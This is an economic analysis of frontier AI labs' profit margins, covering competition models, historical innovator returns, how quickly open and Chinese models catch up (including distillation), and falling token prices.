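When models are equally good, a lab's profit margin is limited to its cost advantage. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) reaches the same result by designing a platform on which companies bid to answer users' queries at a guaranteed quality, for example in medical diagnosis. Over time, almost all the work goes to the cheapest company that meets the standard, and its average profit per query approaches the gap between its own cost and the next-lowest. The margin varied a good deal with the task and the quality required, as one would expect if a stricter standard sometimes excludes the closest competitor.

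The price-gap formula also explains how Anthropic could charge $25 per million tokens when MiniMax charged $1.15. If both models use the same number of tokens, the more expensive one has to be worth at least $23.85 more per million to anyone who rationally buys it. A difference in quality that looks trivial on a benchmark can be worth that much when the work is valuable. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. If the developer's time is worth $100 an hour, the American model justifies the extra cost by saving about six more minutes. If a mistake costs a firm $1,000, a model that is right 99% of the time is worth $10 more per task than one that is right 98% of the time. Such differences can support a large margin,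 but only until a rival matches the better model.

Buyers value the frontier model differently, but most labs charge everyone the same listed price. Suppose a hundred customers have one job each. The frontier model is worth $8 more than the rival to twenty of them and $1 more to the other eighty. Both models still cost 50 cents to run. At $1.50 the lab serves everybody and makes $100. At $8.50 it serves only the twenty and makes $160, so it earns more by giving up four-fifths of the customers. *State of AI* found a similar split on OpenRouter, where closed models captured the high-value tasks and open models the high-volume, lower-value ones.

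Suppose the rival then improves at the demanding work, and the gap shrinks for the twenty customers. The lab lowers its price gradually until the gap reaches $5. At that point, serving only the twenty brings in $100, the same as serving everyone at $1.50. Once the gap falls below $5, the lab's best price drops from about $5.50 to $1.50. A lab can therefore keep high margins through most of a rival's progress and then lose them suddenly, which is a reason not to treat this year's margins as proof of a moat.

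### When a few sellers can keep a margin

Cournot's sellers choose how much to produce, and the price then settles wherever buyers will take it all. A seller who adds output lowers the price of everything it already sells, so each holds back. Let $a$ be the price at which nobody would buy, $b$ the cost of a unit, and $n$ the number of sellers. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the price is

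$$p = \frac{a + nb}{n + 1}$$

If $a$ is $10 and $b$ is 50 cents, two sellers charge $3.67, three charge $2.88 and ten charge $1.36. With three sellers, their combined profit is 37.5% of the largest gain the market could produce. In Bertrand's model, sellers would charge 50 cents and make no profit, whether there were two or ten.

Critics of Cournot's model have traditionally objected that companies set prices, and that few bring a quantity to market and accept whatever it fetches. Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, answered with a two-stage game. Two firms first choose how much capacity to build. After seeing each other's capacity, they compete on price as Bertrand described, except that neither can sell more than its capacity. Under fairly mild assumptions about demand, the only equilibrium is Cournot's. If each firm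 has built just the Cournot quantity, neither gains by undercutting the other, because it already sells everything it can make and couldn't serve any more customers. Kreps and Scheinkman concluded that it is "witless to argue in the abstract" over which model is right, since the answer depends on the details of the market.

In his interview with Patel, Amodei described a market much like this one, in which a few labs, each with a limited amount to invest, buy computing power before they know how much demand there will be. He said this leads to what he thought was called the Cournot equilibrium, in which margins do not fall to zero. His claim that three rational firms won't compete their margins away is too general, because in Bertrand's model two rational firms are enough to do so. Amodei's conclusion depends on limited capacity or on differences between the labs' models, and he believes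 in both.

How much a limit on capacity protects a lab depends on how expensive the limit is to exceed. *Bertrand competition and Cournot outcomes* (Boccard and Wauthy, 2000) extends the two-stage game to allow any number of firms and let each produce beyond its capacity at an extra cost per unit. If the extra cost is at least as high as the Cournot price, the price doesn't change. If it is lower, the price falls to about the level of the extra cost. In the three-seller example, suppose each lab spends 50 cents per unit on planned capacity but can rent more chips at short notice and serve an additional unit for $1. The price then drops from $2.88 to $1.

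Labs already have a reserve of this kind in the chips they use for training. In an example he gave Patel, Amodei supposed that about half of a lab's computing power goes to training and half to inference. While labs are racing, moving a chip from training to inference slows down the next model. If progress stopped, labs would have little other use for their training chips, and each could roughly double the number of customers it serves. If inference also needed less computing power, the same chips could serve even more. Limited capacity would therefore protect the labs least if progress stopped, unless demand grew fast enough to absorb all the new supply, which it might for some years.

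Differences between products protect profits more reliably than a lead in quality does. Suppose two language models are equally good on average and each costs 50 cents to run. The keenest customers of each would pay $1 more for their favourite, and everyone else's preferences are spread evenly between these two extremes. In the standard economic model, both labs charge $1.50. A frontier lab with a $1 lead in quality could charge the same price, but here both labs earn the margin and neither has to stay ahead.

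Amodei says the models do differ in this way. He told Patel that Claude, GPT and Gemini have different styles and are good at different types of coding. Models can differ like this and still have equal scores on an index. Suppose one model is worth $10 for programming and $9 for mathematics, and another is worth $9 for programming and $10 for mathematics. Their averages are the same, but each lab can earn at least $1 on the work its model does better, however low its rival's price. So we can't tell from Narayanan and Kapur's clustered benchmarks how interchangeable the models are for a particular job. These differences might not last, though. Once the labs had stopped advancing, each could fix its model's weak subjects, and followers could train on the outputs of whichever model was best at each subject.

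Amodei prefers to compare AI to cloud computing, in which companies rent out storage and processing power from their data centres. Cloud computing has three or four large suppliers whose services differ less than AI models do, and its profits are neither astronomical nor zero. He attributes this to the cost of entry. An investor with $100 billion would have to match the incumbents' skill as well as their spending, and would reduce everyone's profits by succeeding. Narayanan and Kapur instead think cloud companies avoided the low profits typical of infrastructure by acquiring features of software, such as services that are hard to leave, fees for moving data out, and contracts that commit customers to spending a set amount. On their account, the labs can expect similar profits only if they can keep customers in similar ways.

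Amodei also acknowledged that his case could weaken if AI models learn to build AI models, because the expertise that keeps newcomers out could then spread to everyone. He thought this would happen only well after AI had become extremely capable, and that it would remove the moats around every other industry at the same time.

### What earlier innovators kept

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept roughly 2% of the gains from their innovations and that nearly all the rest went to consumers. A later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), made estimates for both major industries and the whole non-farm business economy, and again concluded that innovators' profits were a minuscule fraction of the benefit to society. An alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold would be rich only until the neighbours copied the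 recipe and the price of gold fell almost to that of lead.

Nordhaus measured profit, so his 2% isn't directly comparable with BlueDot's suggestion that AI companies might take 25% of the benefit as revenue. His figure is also an average over the whole economy, including many improvements that nobody could have patented or kept secret, and some innovators kept far more. It is most useful as a starting point. Someone who expects the labs to keep a quarter of the value as profit is predicting that they will keep more than ten times the average share, and should be able to explain why.

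Narayanan and Kapur looked for closer precedents in six industries that needed heavy investment: railways, electricity, telecommunications, airlines, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. They argue that in the first four, competition, regulation or commoditisation left the builders with thin margins and ruined many of them. They say that during the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep 2% to 4% of their revenue as net profit, which often gives their investors less than they could have earned elsewhere.

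A lab's profits during a shortage of computing power could be temporary, as the early success of American railways was. Demand for railways at first exceeded capacity, and Narayanan and Kapur cite an estimate that railway capital returned 15% a year up to 1860, including indirect returns. Capacity then caught up, competition reduced margins, and many railway companies went bankrupt.

The two exceptions are cloud computing and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that has a near-monopoly on making the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur infer that a capital-intensive industry can keep its margins only by becoming more like software or by becoming concentrated. Enterprise software, which they studied for contrast, has had gross margins of 75% or more for decades. They expect frontier AI to stay competitive, so they think the labs will have to become more like software companies by selling products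 built on their models. But six industries are a small sample, and the two exceptions are also the two that most resemble AI. Someone who gave those two more weight than the others could find the same history mildly encouraging for the labs.

Researchers also disagree about why the railways and utilities earned so little. Narayanan and Kapur see thin margins as inherent in the economics, but they report that Mihir Kshirsagar, their colleague at Princeton, gives regulation as the main reason. Kshirsagar notes in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of America's railway mileage. Railway owners still struggled to pay their debts, so a lack of concentration can't have been the whole problem. Regulators eventually required "reasonable and just" rates, so a railway could not charge a farmer more just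 because the farm had become more productive. Electricity companies likewise sold power at regulated rates, whatever their customers made with it.

Kshirsagar's explanation goes beyond regulation. Railways couldn't easily see which farms were most profitable, and running a farm required different skills from running a railway. Telephone and internet companies also had little idea which websites were succeeding. He thinks AI companies face none of these limits. No regulator caps the price of a token. A company that sells access to a model can observe what its customers build and then compete with them, and Microsoft and Google already sell the kinds of software in which AI is most useful.

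The timing suggests that regulation was not the only cause. Many railways failed after the Panic of 1873, but Congress did not pass the Interstate Commerce Act until 1887, and Kshirsagar says its constraints took nearly two more decades to become effective. Overbuilding also seems a much more likely cause of the collapse in fibre prices than price control. Regulation is a better explanation for electricity, because each company was usually the only supplier in its area. AI labs have neither price controls nor local monopolies, so electricity companies may be a poor guide to their future.

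Charging by use captures value only when the seller has some power over the price. A customer whose product becomes popular will buy more tokens, but if competition has pushed the price down to marginal cost, the lab makes nothing on them. Kshirsagar's argument that uncapped prices let AI companies share in their customers' success therefore depends on the sellers having that power. He believes they will, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google have tied the leading labs to their own infrastructure, and he regards open-weight models as the main thing that could prevent it.

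An innovator can also earn good margins and still keep little or nothing. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed rescuing. They say EMI had spent all the revenue from the scanner on staying ahead of competitors. EMI also had a large music business, so the scanner may not account for all of its difficulties. Still, the example shows how the labs' owners could gain little even if Amodei is right about margins. He expects companies to compete by raising their research budgets. If three labs each made a comfortable profit on inference and spent it all trying to overtake the others, most of the benefit would go to their customers in the form of better models.

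### Could the labs make it up in volume?

Narayanan and Kapur argue that AI companies could not sell enough to get rich on a small margin. AI infrastructure is projected to cost $4 trillion to $8 trillion by the early 2030s. They assume that its builders must recover the money over five years, which is $800 billion to $1.6 trillion a year. They calculate that at a net margin of 5%, AI companies would need annual revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion, and the higher figure is about a quarter of the world's GDP.

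This appears to count the investment twice. Net margin is what remains after all expenses, including depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over the years it lasts. If a taxi driver buys a $50,000 car and expects it to last five years, the accounts deduct $10,000 a year for it. If the driver's net profit over those five years is zero, the fares have still paid for the car. If the net profit also had to cover the car's price, the fares would have to pay for it twice.

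Similarly, a company that spreads the cost of $4 trillion of equipment over five years deducts $800 billion a year before it reports any profit. Narayanan and Kapur's calculation then requires another $800 billion of profit. Labs often rent their chips from cloud companies, but the result is the same because the rent is an expense for the lab and repays the cloud company for the chips. The calculation would be right if the 5% were a margin before depreciation, but Narayanan and Kapur compare it with airlines' net margins, which already deduct the cost of the aircraft.

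If investors instead want their money back over five years with a return of 10% a year, they need about $1.06 trillion a year on an investment of $4 trillion, or about $2.11 trillion a year on $8 trillion. Revenue must also cover electricity, staff and other running costs. If these are as large as the depreciation, which is only a guess, the total revenue required is about $1.9 trillion to $3.7 trillion a year, roughly a ninth of Narayanan and Kapur's figure.

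The range also depends on how long the chips last. Kshirsagar and Chen (2025), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, argue that AI chips have a useful life of one to three years, because they wear out and better ones replace them, while companies' accounts assume five or six. If all the equipment had to pay for itself in three years, the range would rise to about $2.4 trillion to $4.8 trillion. Three years is too pessimistic for buildings and power lines, which last much longer. Kshirsagar and Chen also cite an estimate by the consultancy Bain that AI companies will fall $800 billion a year short of the revenue they need by 2030, and they put the shortfall at more than $1.5 trillion after allowing for faster replacement. These figures are shortfalls, not totals, but they fit a requirement of a few trillion dollars much better than one of $16 trillion.

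Even the corrected requirement is very large compared with McKinsey's range of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion for the annual benefit. Its lower end, $1.9 trillion, is more than 40% of McKinsey's highest figure, and its upper end exceeds McKinsey's lowest. Investors in AI infrastructure must therefore expect either that AI will be worth considerably more than McKinsey estimated, or that its sellers will collect an unusually large share. Narayanan and Kapur expect the value to be far larger. But selling more tokens helps a lab recover its training costs only if the price stays above marginal cost.

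## How fast do rivals catch up when a leader stops improving?

The best open-weight models have been matching closed models' overall test scores roughly four to eight months after the closed models came out, depending on the tests. If a leading lab stopped improving its model, rivals would probably match its scores within about a year. They might take longer to match it on long, difficult work, which customers have been most willing to pay extra for.

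### How a lead leaks away

Labs trying to catch up have far less computing power than the leaders and less income to buy more. Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Stewart reports that six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

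Copying saves rivals some of the work. Once a lab has shown that something is possible, others know it is worth trying, and published papers may give them much of the method. A small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same benchmark scores 4.3 months later, according to *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Ho's colleagues estimate, very roughly, that R1 took a tenth as much computing power to train as o1.

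Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, as some did when they left OpenAI for the French lab Mistral. Ho doubts this favours the followers much, because people move in both directions. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers around twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. The leaders can also read the followers' papers.

But Ho is asking whether followers can keep up with leaders who are still improving. If a new method makes every lab twice as efficient, a leader with ten times a follower's computing power still has a tenfold advantage. The method also lets the follower reach any given level of ability with half the computing power, and if the leader has stopped improving, the follower only needs to reach the level where the leader stopped.

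A follower can match a leader's model with much less computation. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though it marks that figure as speculative. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out eight and a half months later and took about 9.7 × 10²⁴, roughly a seventh as many. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the two models about equally capable. Using less computation can shorten the time to catch up only so far, because even a follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own.

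### How much does distillation explain?

A lab that distils another's model sends it questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes an early case. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. A team pays for such answers only once and can reuse them to train later models.

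In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI attributed most of China's AI progress to distillation. In a joint advisory, they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They called this the core of the companies' strategy and said it made developing a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, according to the Associated Press (2026).

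Some details of the agencies' accusation are hard to accept. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release it until the end of September 2025. They also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, and Lambert judges in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that it probably came too late to have any effect. Mistakes like these are a reason to be cautious about how precisely the agencies can measure the effect of distillation, though they don't show that the general accusation is false.

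A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer they gave, so the amounts of data involved are a better guide.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lambert estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that MiniMax and Moonshot collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used 20 billion at the comparable stage of training,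 so he thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible. Anthropic's counts exclude exchanges it didn't trace and any with other companies' models.

Lambert still doubts that distillation is crucial in determining how far the Chinese labs trail. Distillation is most useful for getting a model started on a new kind of task. After that, the model needs reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Another model's attempts can't replace its own. Labs now do far more reinforcement learning than in 2024, so he expects distillation to contribute a shrinking share of the final result.

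Ho guesses that distillation lets a lab get close to frontier ability with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. The evidence is patchy, and smaller models benefit less from distillation. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 62.1%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 33.8%. Distillation therefore probably explains much of why followers need so little computing power, but they would still have made much of their progress without it.

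### What the measurements find

Epoch AI found that the best open model trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured this lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open model so far and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. Over the same period, the best open model scored an average of 8 points below the best closed one, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

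Those two results seem to disagree. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculates the same pace for OpenAI's models. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

Most of the difference comes from what Epoch counts as catching up. An open model qualifies if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the resampled versions of the data, so it can qualify even if it is probably worse. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous November, scored 153.5, but both scores are uncertain enough that K2.6 may well count as having caught up. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The remaining month could easily be because labs release models at irregular intervals and 14 points a year is only an average. Six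 or seven months is the more useful figure for a lab's margins, because customers can value a better model even when the difference isn't statistically significant.

Mozilla used a measure that is closer to actual work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and put open models about 4.4 months behind, so closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. In its fit, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, even with closed models still improving. However, Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and small errors in either growth rate could change the forecast considerably.

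Cloutier and colleagues argue that no single set of tests can measure models from different years, because developers master each benchmark and then lose interest in it. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and chose tests typical of each. For the first era, they compared Meta's Llama-2-70B with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on simple word problems, short programming exercises and multiple-choice questions. They found that in each era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. However, they had only three eras to compare and chose the benchmarks partly by taste. By the time an open model matches the first closed model of an era, the closed labs have usually released better ones.

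Their account of how the gap changes is more relevant to a lab that stops improving. The gap widens when a frontier lab makes an advance and narrows as rivals work out what the lab did. A lab that had stopped improving would no longer widen it.

Frontier labs' models are closer in capability to each other than to open models. In May 2026, Epoch scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark at 155.1. The gap between the highest and lowest of these scores equals less than four months of progress at the usual pace, and the confidence intervals overlap.

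### Why some tests show a wider gap

In an evaluation published in May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI fixed its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two whose tasks are not public. It then estimated each model's ability much as examiners compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. But on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old. The table shows some of CAISI's scores, including those of GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI.

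| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 87% | 96% |
| Software tasks, public (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 73% | 81% |
| Software tasks, not public (PortBench) | 44% | 41% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 32% | 71% |

V4 Pro scores close to GPT-5.5 on the well-known public tests but far below it on the last two tests. By CAISI's overall estimate, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

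This pattern probably arises partly because developers tune open models to public benchmarks, as many people say. But GPT-5.4 mini, which isn't open, has almost the same scores as V4 Pro. Ho notes that OpenAI's mini models do worse on tests that need a lot of factual recall, and suspects that distilled models in general do better on benchmarks than in other use. The public tests may also be too easy to show differences between the models, since no model can score much above 97%.

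*How far behind are open models* also finds a wider gap on private tests. For 17 benchmarks, it measures how long open models took to match each score after a closed model first reached it, usually in steps of five percentage points. In 2026 open models were about four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Both gaps were smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and have grown since. The comparison is weaker because testers often run open models through outside companies to keep private questions secret, and those companies sometimes serve the models badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

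Most of the lags measured by more specialised tests fall between the two estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months in judging from photographs whether people had assembled furniture correctly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months.

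A model's estimated lag can depend more on the index used than on the model itself. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind the American frontier on the company Artificial Analysis's index, but more than five months behind on Epoch's. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese labs have concentrated on both.

It is hard to find a clear trend in these estimates. Cloutier and colleagues find that rivals are catching up faster, while the LessWrong post reports a growing gap. Epoch's average gap rose only slightly, from three months in its October 2025 study to four. For general ability, six to eight months seems a better estimate than four.

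### When the target stands still

All of these lags look backwards, at how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is today. A lab that is thinking of stopping needs to know how long followers will take to become as good as its own model is today. Let $G$ be the gap in index points, $r_L$ the leader's rate of progress and $r_F$ the followers'. Then

$$\text{lag looking back} = \frac{G}{r_L} \qquad \text{time to reach a leader that has stopped} = \frac{G}{r_F}$$

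If the leader is 8 points ahead and both sides have been gaining 14 points a year, followers are about seven months behind and, at the same pace, would take about seven months to catch up once the leader stopped improving. If they slowed to 7 points a year after the leader stopped, they would take about fourteen months.

Rivals can take longer to catch up when the leader has just made a large advance. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, launched in April 2026, had an estimated score of 161 points. scaling01 projected that the best Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, eleven months after the launch, with a range of about nine to fourteen months. Separate trends for the two fastest Chinese labsduced the projected lag to just under nine months. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found a similar contrast in June. An open model called GLM-5.2 scored 51 on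 the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model had already reached 60. A short lag at a level followers have reached is therefore weak evidence of how long they will take to reach a higher one.

Matching the leader at everything would take longer still, because models with the same overall score can differ a good deal on particular kinds of work.

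If the leading labs hit a technical ceiling, followers would be working towards a level the leaders had already reached, at a cost that kept falling. At recent rates, they would match the leaders' scores in between seven and fourteen months. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which they would stop doing under a ceiling. But whatever stopped the leaders could also slow the followers as they approached the same level. For example, if the leaders' last few points had taken enormous amounts of computing power, the followers might need years to gain them.

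If only one lab stopped improving, it would lose its lead much sooner. Its closest competitors are other frontier labs, which would overtake it within about four months, based on the scores from May 2026. A lab that was level with them when it stopped would be 14 points behind after a year, a much larger gap than the 8 points that separated open models from the frontier.

In a shared stop, how quickly the followers catch up depends heavily on whether the leaders stop completely or only slow down. If the leaders halved their pace to 7 points a year and the followers kept gaining 14, the followers would take about fourteen months to close an 8-point gap, twice as long as if the leaders had stopped. If the followers slowed by the same number of points a year as the leaders, the gap would stay at 8 points.

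If the leaders all stop improving, followers also no longer have an ever-stronger model to distil, but this shouldn't slow them much while they are catching up. As long as the leaders sell access to their models, followers can keep collecting answers on tasks those models still do better. They would run short of useful answers only as they caught up, and would then need their own discoveries to go further. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle innovation and leave developers dependent on more advanced labs. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If they are right, many followers might reach roughly the leaders' level and then stay there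 for some time.

Distilled models sometimes outperform the models they were trained to imitate, though. Lambert points out that a version of Claude Sonnet was once better than Claude Opus, the larger model from which Anthropic had distilled it.

Followers would have more trouble if the leaders stopped selling access to their models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, based partly on visits to most of the leading Chinese labs, predicts that this setback would be temporary. It expects independent labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to suffer most, because labs inside companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on data from their parents' other businesses. Followers can also learn from each other. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American lab Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 to train its own model, Inkling.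 Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open models may be easier to learn from.

### What rivals may not copy quickly

Reinforcement learning requires tasks for a model to practise on, software to run them and a way of scoring the results. A rival that collects a model's answers gets none of these. Lambert says obtaining the tasks is now often the hardest part. American labs buy many of theirs from specialist companies, which pay software engineers and management consultants to write and grade examples. According to Interconnected, China has no comparable industry, and one Chinese team that tried local suppliers found their work poor. But it argues that such an industry is easy to enter and would appear once Chinese labs were willing to pay for it. Private training tasks may therefore protect a lead for a year or two, but probably not for a decade.

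Reliability on long tasks is probably harder to copy, because small differences compound. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time and one that does so 99% of the time would score almost the same on a benchmark of single steps. But if a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, the first model finishes about 90% of the time and the second about 37%. Mozilla reports a difference of about this size on a test of finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, where Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%.

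Mozilla argues that open and closed models differ little in practice, since both can do tasks of under eight hours and neither can do tasks of more than twelve. This overstates how close the open models are, because METR's measure requires success only half the time. A firm that wants to stop checking the work needs a much higher success rate, and a closed model could be considerably more reliable than an open one on tasks that both can sometimes complete.

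Public measurements also leave out models that labs keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up partly because American labs were holding back their best models. If so, a lab that stopped training today might have a longer lead than its released models do. Rivals can't distil a model they can't use, though they can hire the people who built it. But to earn money from the model, the lab would have to sell access to it or to products built on it, and rivals could then start collecting the model's answers.

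## Do prices and buyers show that models are interchangeable?

When several companies can supply the same ability, its price should fall towards the cost of running the models that provide it. This has happened very quickly. But the best models on sale have not become much cheaper, and most spending still goes to closed models, which cost about ten times as much as open ones with similar test scores. Buyers seem to treat models as interchangeable for work that many models can do, and to pay a lot more for models that are better at harder work.

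### The price of an ability and the price of the best model

Suppose a lab sells its best model for $10 per million tokens. A year later, it sells a better one for $10 and a small one that matches last year's best for $1. Customers who are satisfied with last year's performance now pay 90% less per token, while those who always want the best model pay the same as before.

For *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), Epoch AI's researchers tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI reasoning model that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, for about $0.30 a question in January 2025. (The paper calls the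 model o3, but the date fits the smaller o3-mini.) Less than eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question.

Prices fell fastest for new abilities. The price of reaching a given score fell by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that labs can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology remove it. The price-gap formula also predicts a shrinking premium for a leader whose rivals are catching up. The data can't confirm this explanation, because they contain prices and not costs, and prices may have fallen faster early on because engineers found the largest savings first. Nils Lehr, a reader, pointed out in a comment on the article that labs may also be selling below cost, in which case investors are paying for part of the fall.

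The early rate matters most to a lab that stops improving its best model. If prices fall 66% a quarter, an ability that costs $1 when new costs 34 cents after three months and about 12 cents after six. The lab could keep reducing its own running costs, but to keep its customers it would have to match the prices of its rivals' newer models.

Studies using other methods found slower price declines. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* groups models by price instead of ability. Prices halved every 1.10 years among models that cost less than 50 cents per million input tokens, and every 1.55 years among those between 50 cents and $5. Prices of flagship models, which cost more than $5, showed almost no trend.

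These tiers are a poor guide to what any one buyer pays. The fitted curves explain only 19% of the price variation in the cheapest tier, 31% in the middle and 3% at the top. A flagship also leaves its tier when its price drops below $5, which makes flagship prices look steadier than they are. The study attributes the lack of a trend at the top to reasoning models, which cost 31.5 times as much as other models on average. But that average covers just four quarters, in which reasoning models cost 83, 19, 0.5 and 23 times as much.

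*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares several of these prices in one dataset of 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year. The average price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year, but the models on sale at the end of the period were much more capable. After adjusting for capability, Zhu estimates that prices fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

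| What stays the same from year to year | Change in price per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score, bought as cheaply as possible | −92% | Roodman and Bye |
| The cheapest price tier | −47% | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
| The middle price tier | −36% | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
| Capability, averaged over all models on sale | −40% | Zhu |
| One particular model | −7% | Zhu |
| Nothing (the average model on sale) | +7% | Zhu |

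Epoch's figure is larger than Zhu's partly because Epoch tracks the price of the cheapest model, while Zhu averages the prices of all models on sale, including overpriced ones. Epoch also counts the savings when a model needs fewer tokens to reach an answer. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but had data for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier and could not establish a decline.

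Zhu also estimated how much more companies charge for a better model. One standard deviation of extra capability multiplied the price by about 3.5 in the thirteen months to February 2025 and by 1.9 in the thirteen months to July 2026. (A more cautious method gives 2.2 and 1.6.) The premium for quality therefore seems to have shrunk, as one would expect if more rivals were offering models almost as good as the best. However, six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check showed signs that their questions were in newer models' training data. If so, the capability scale exaggerates how much better those models are, and the premium for a real improvement has shrunk less than estimated.

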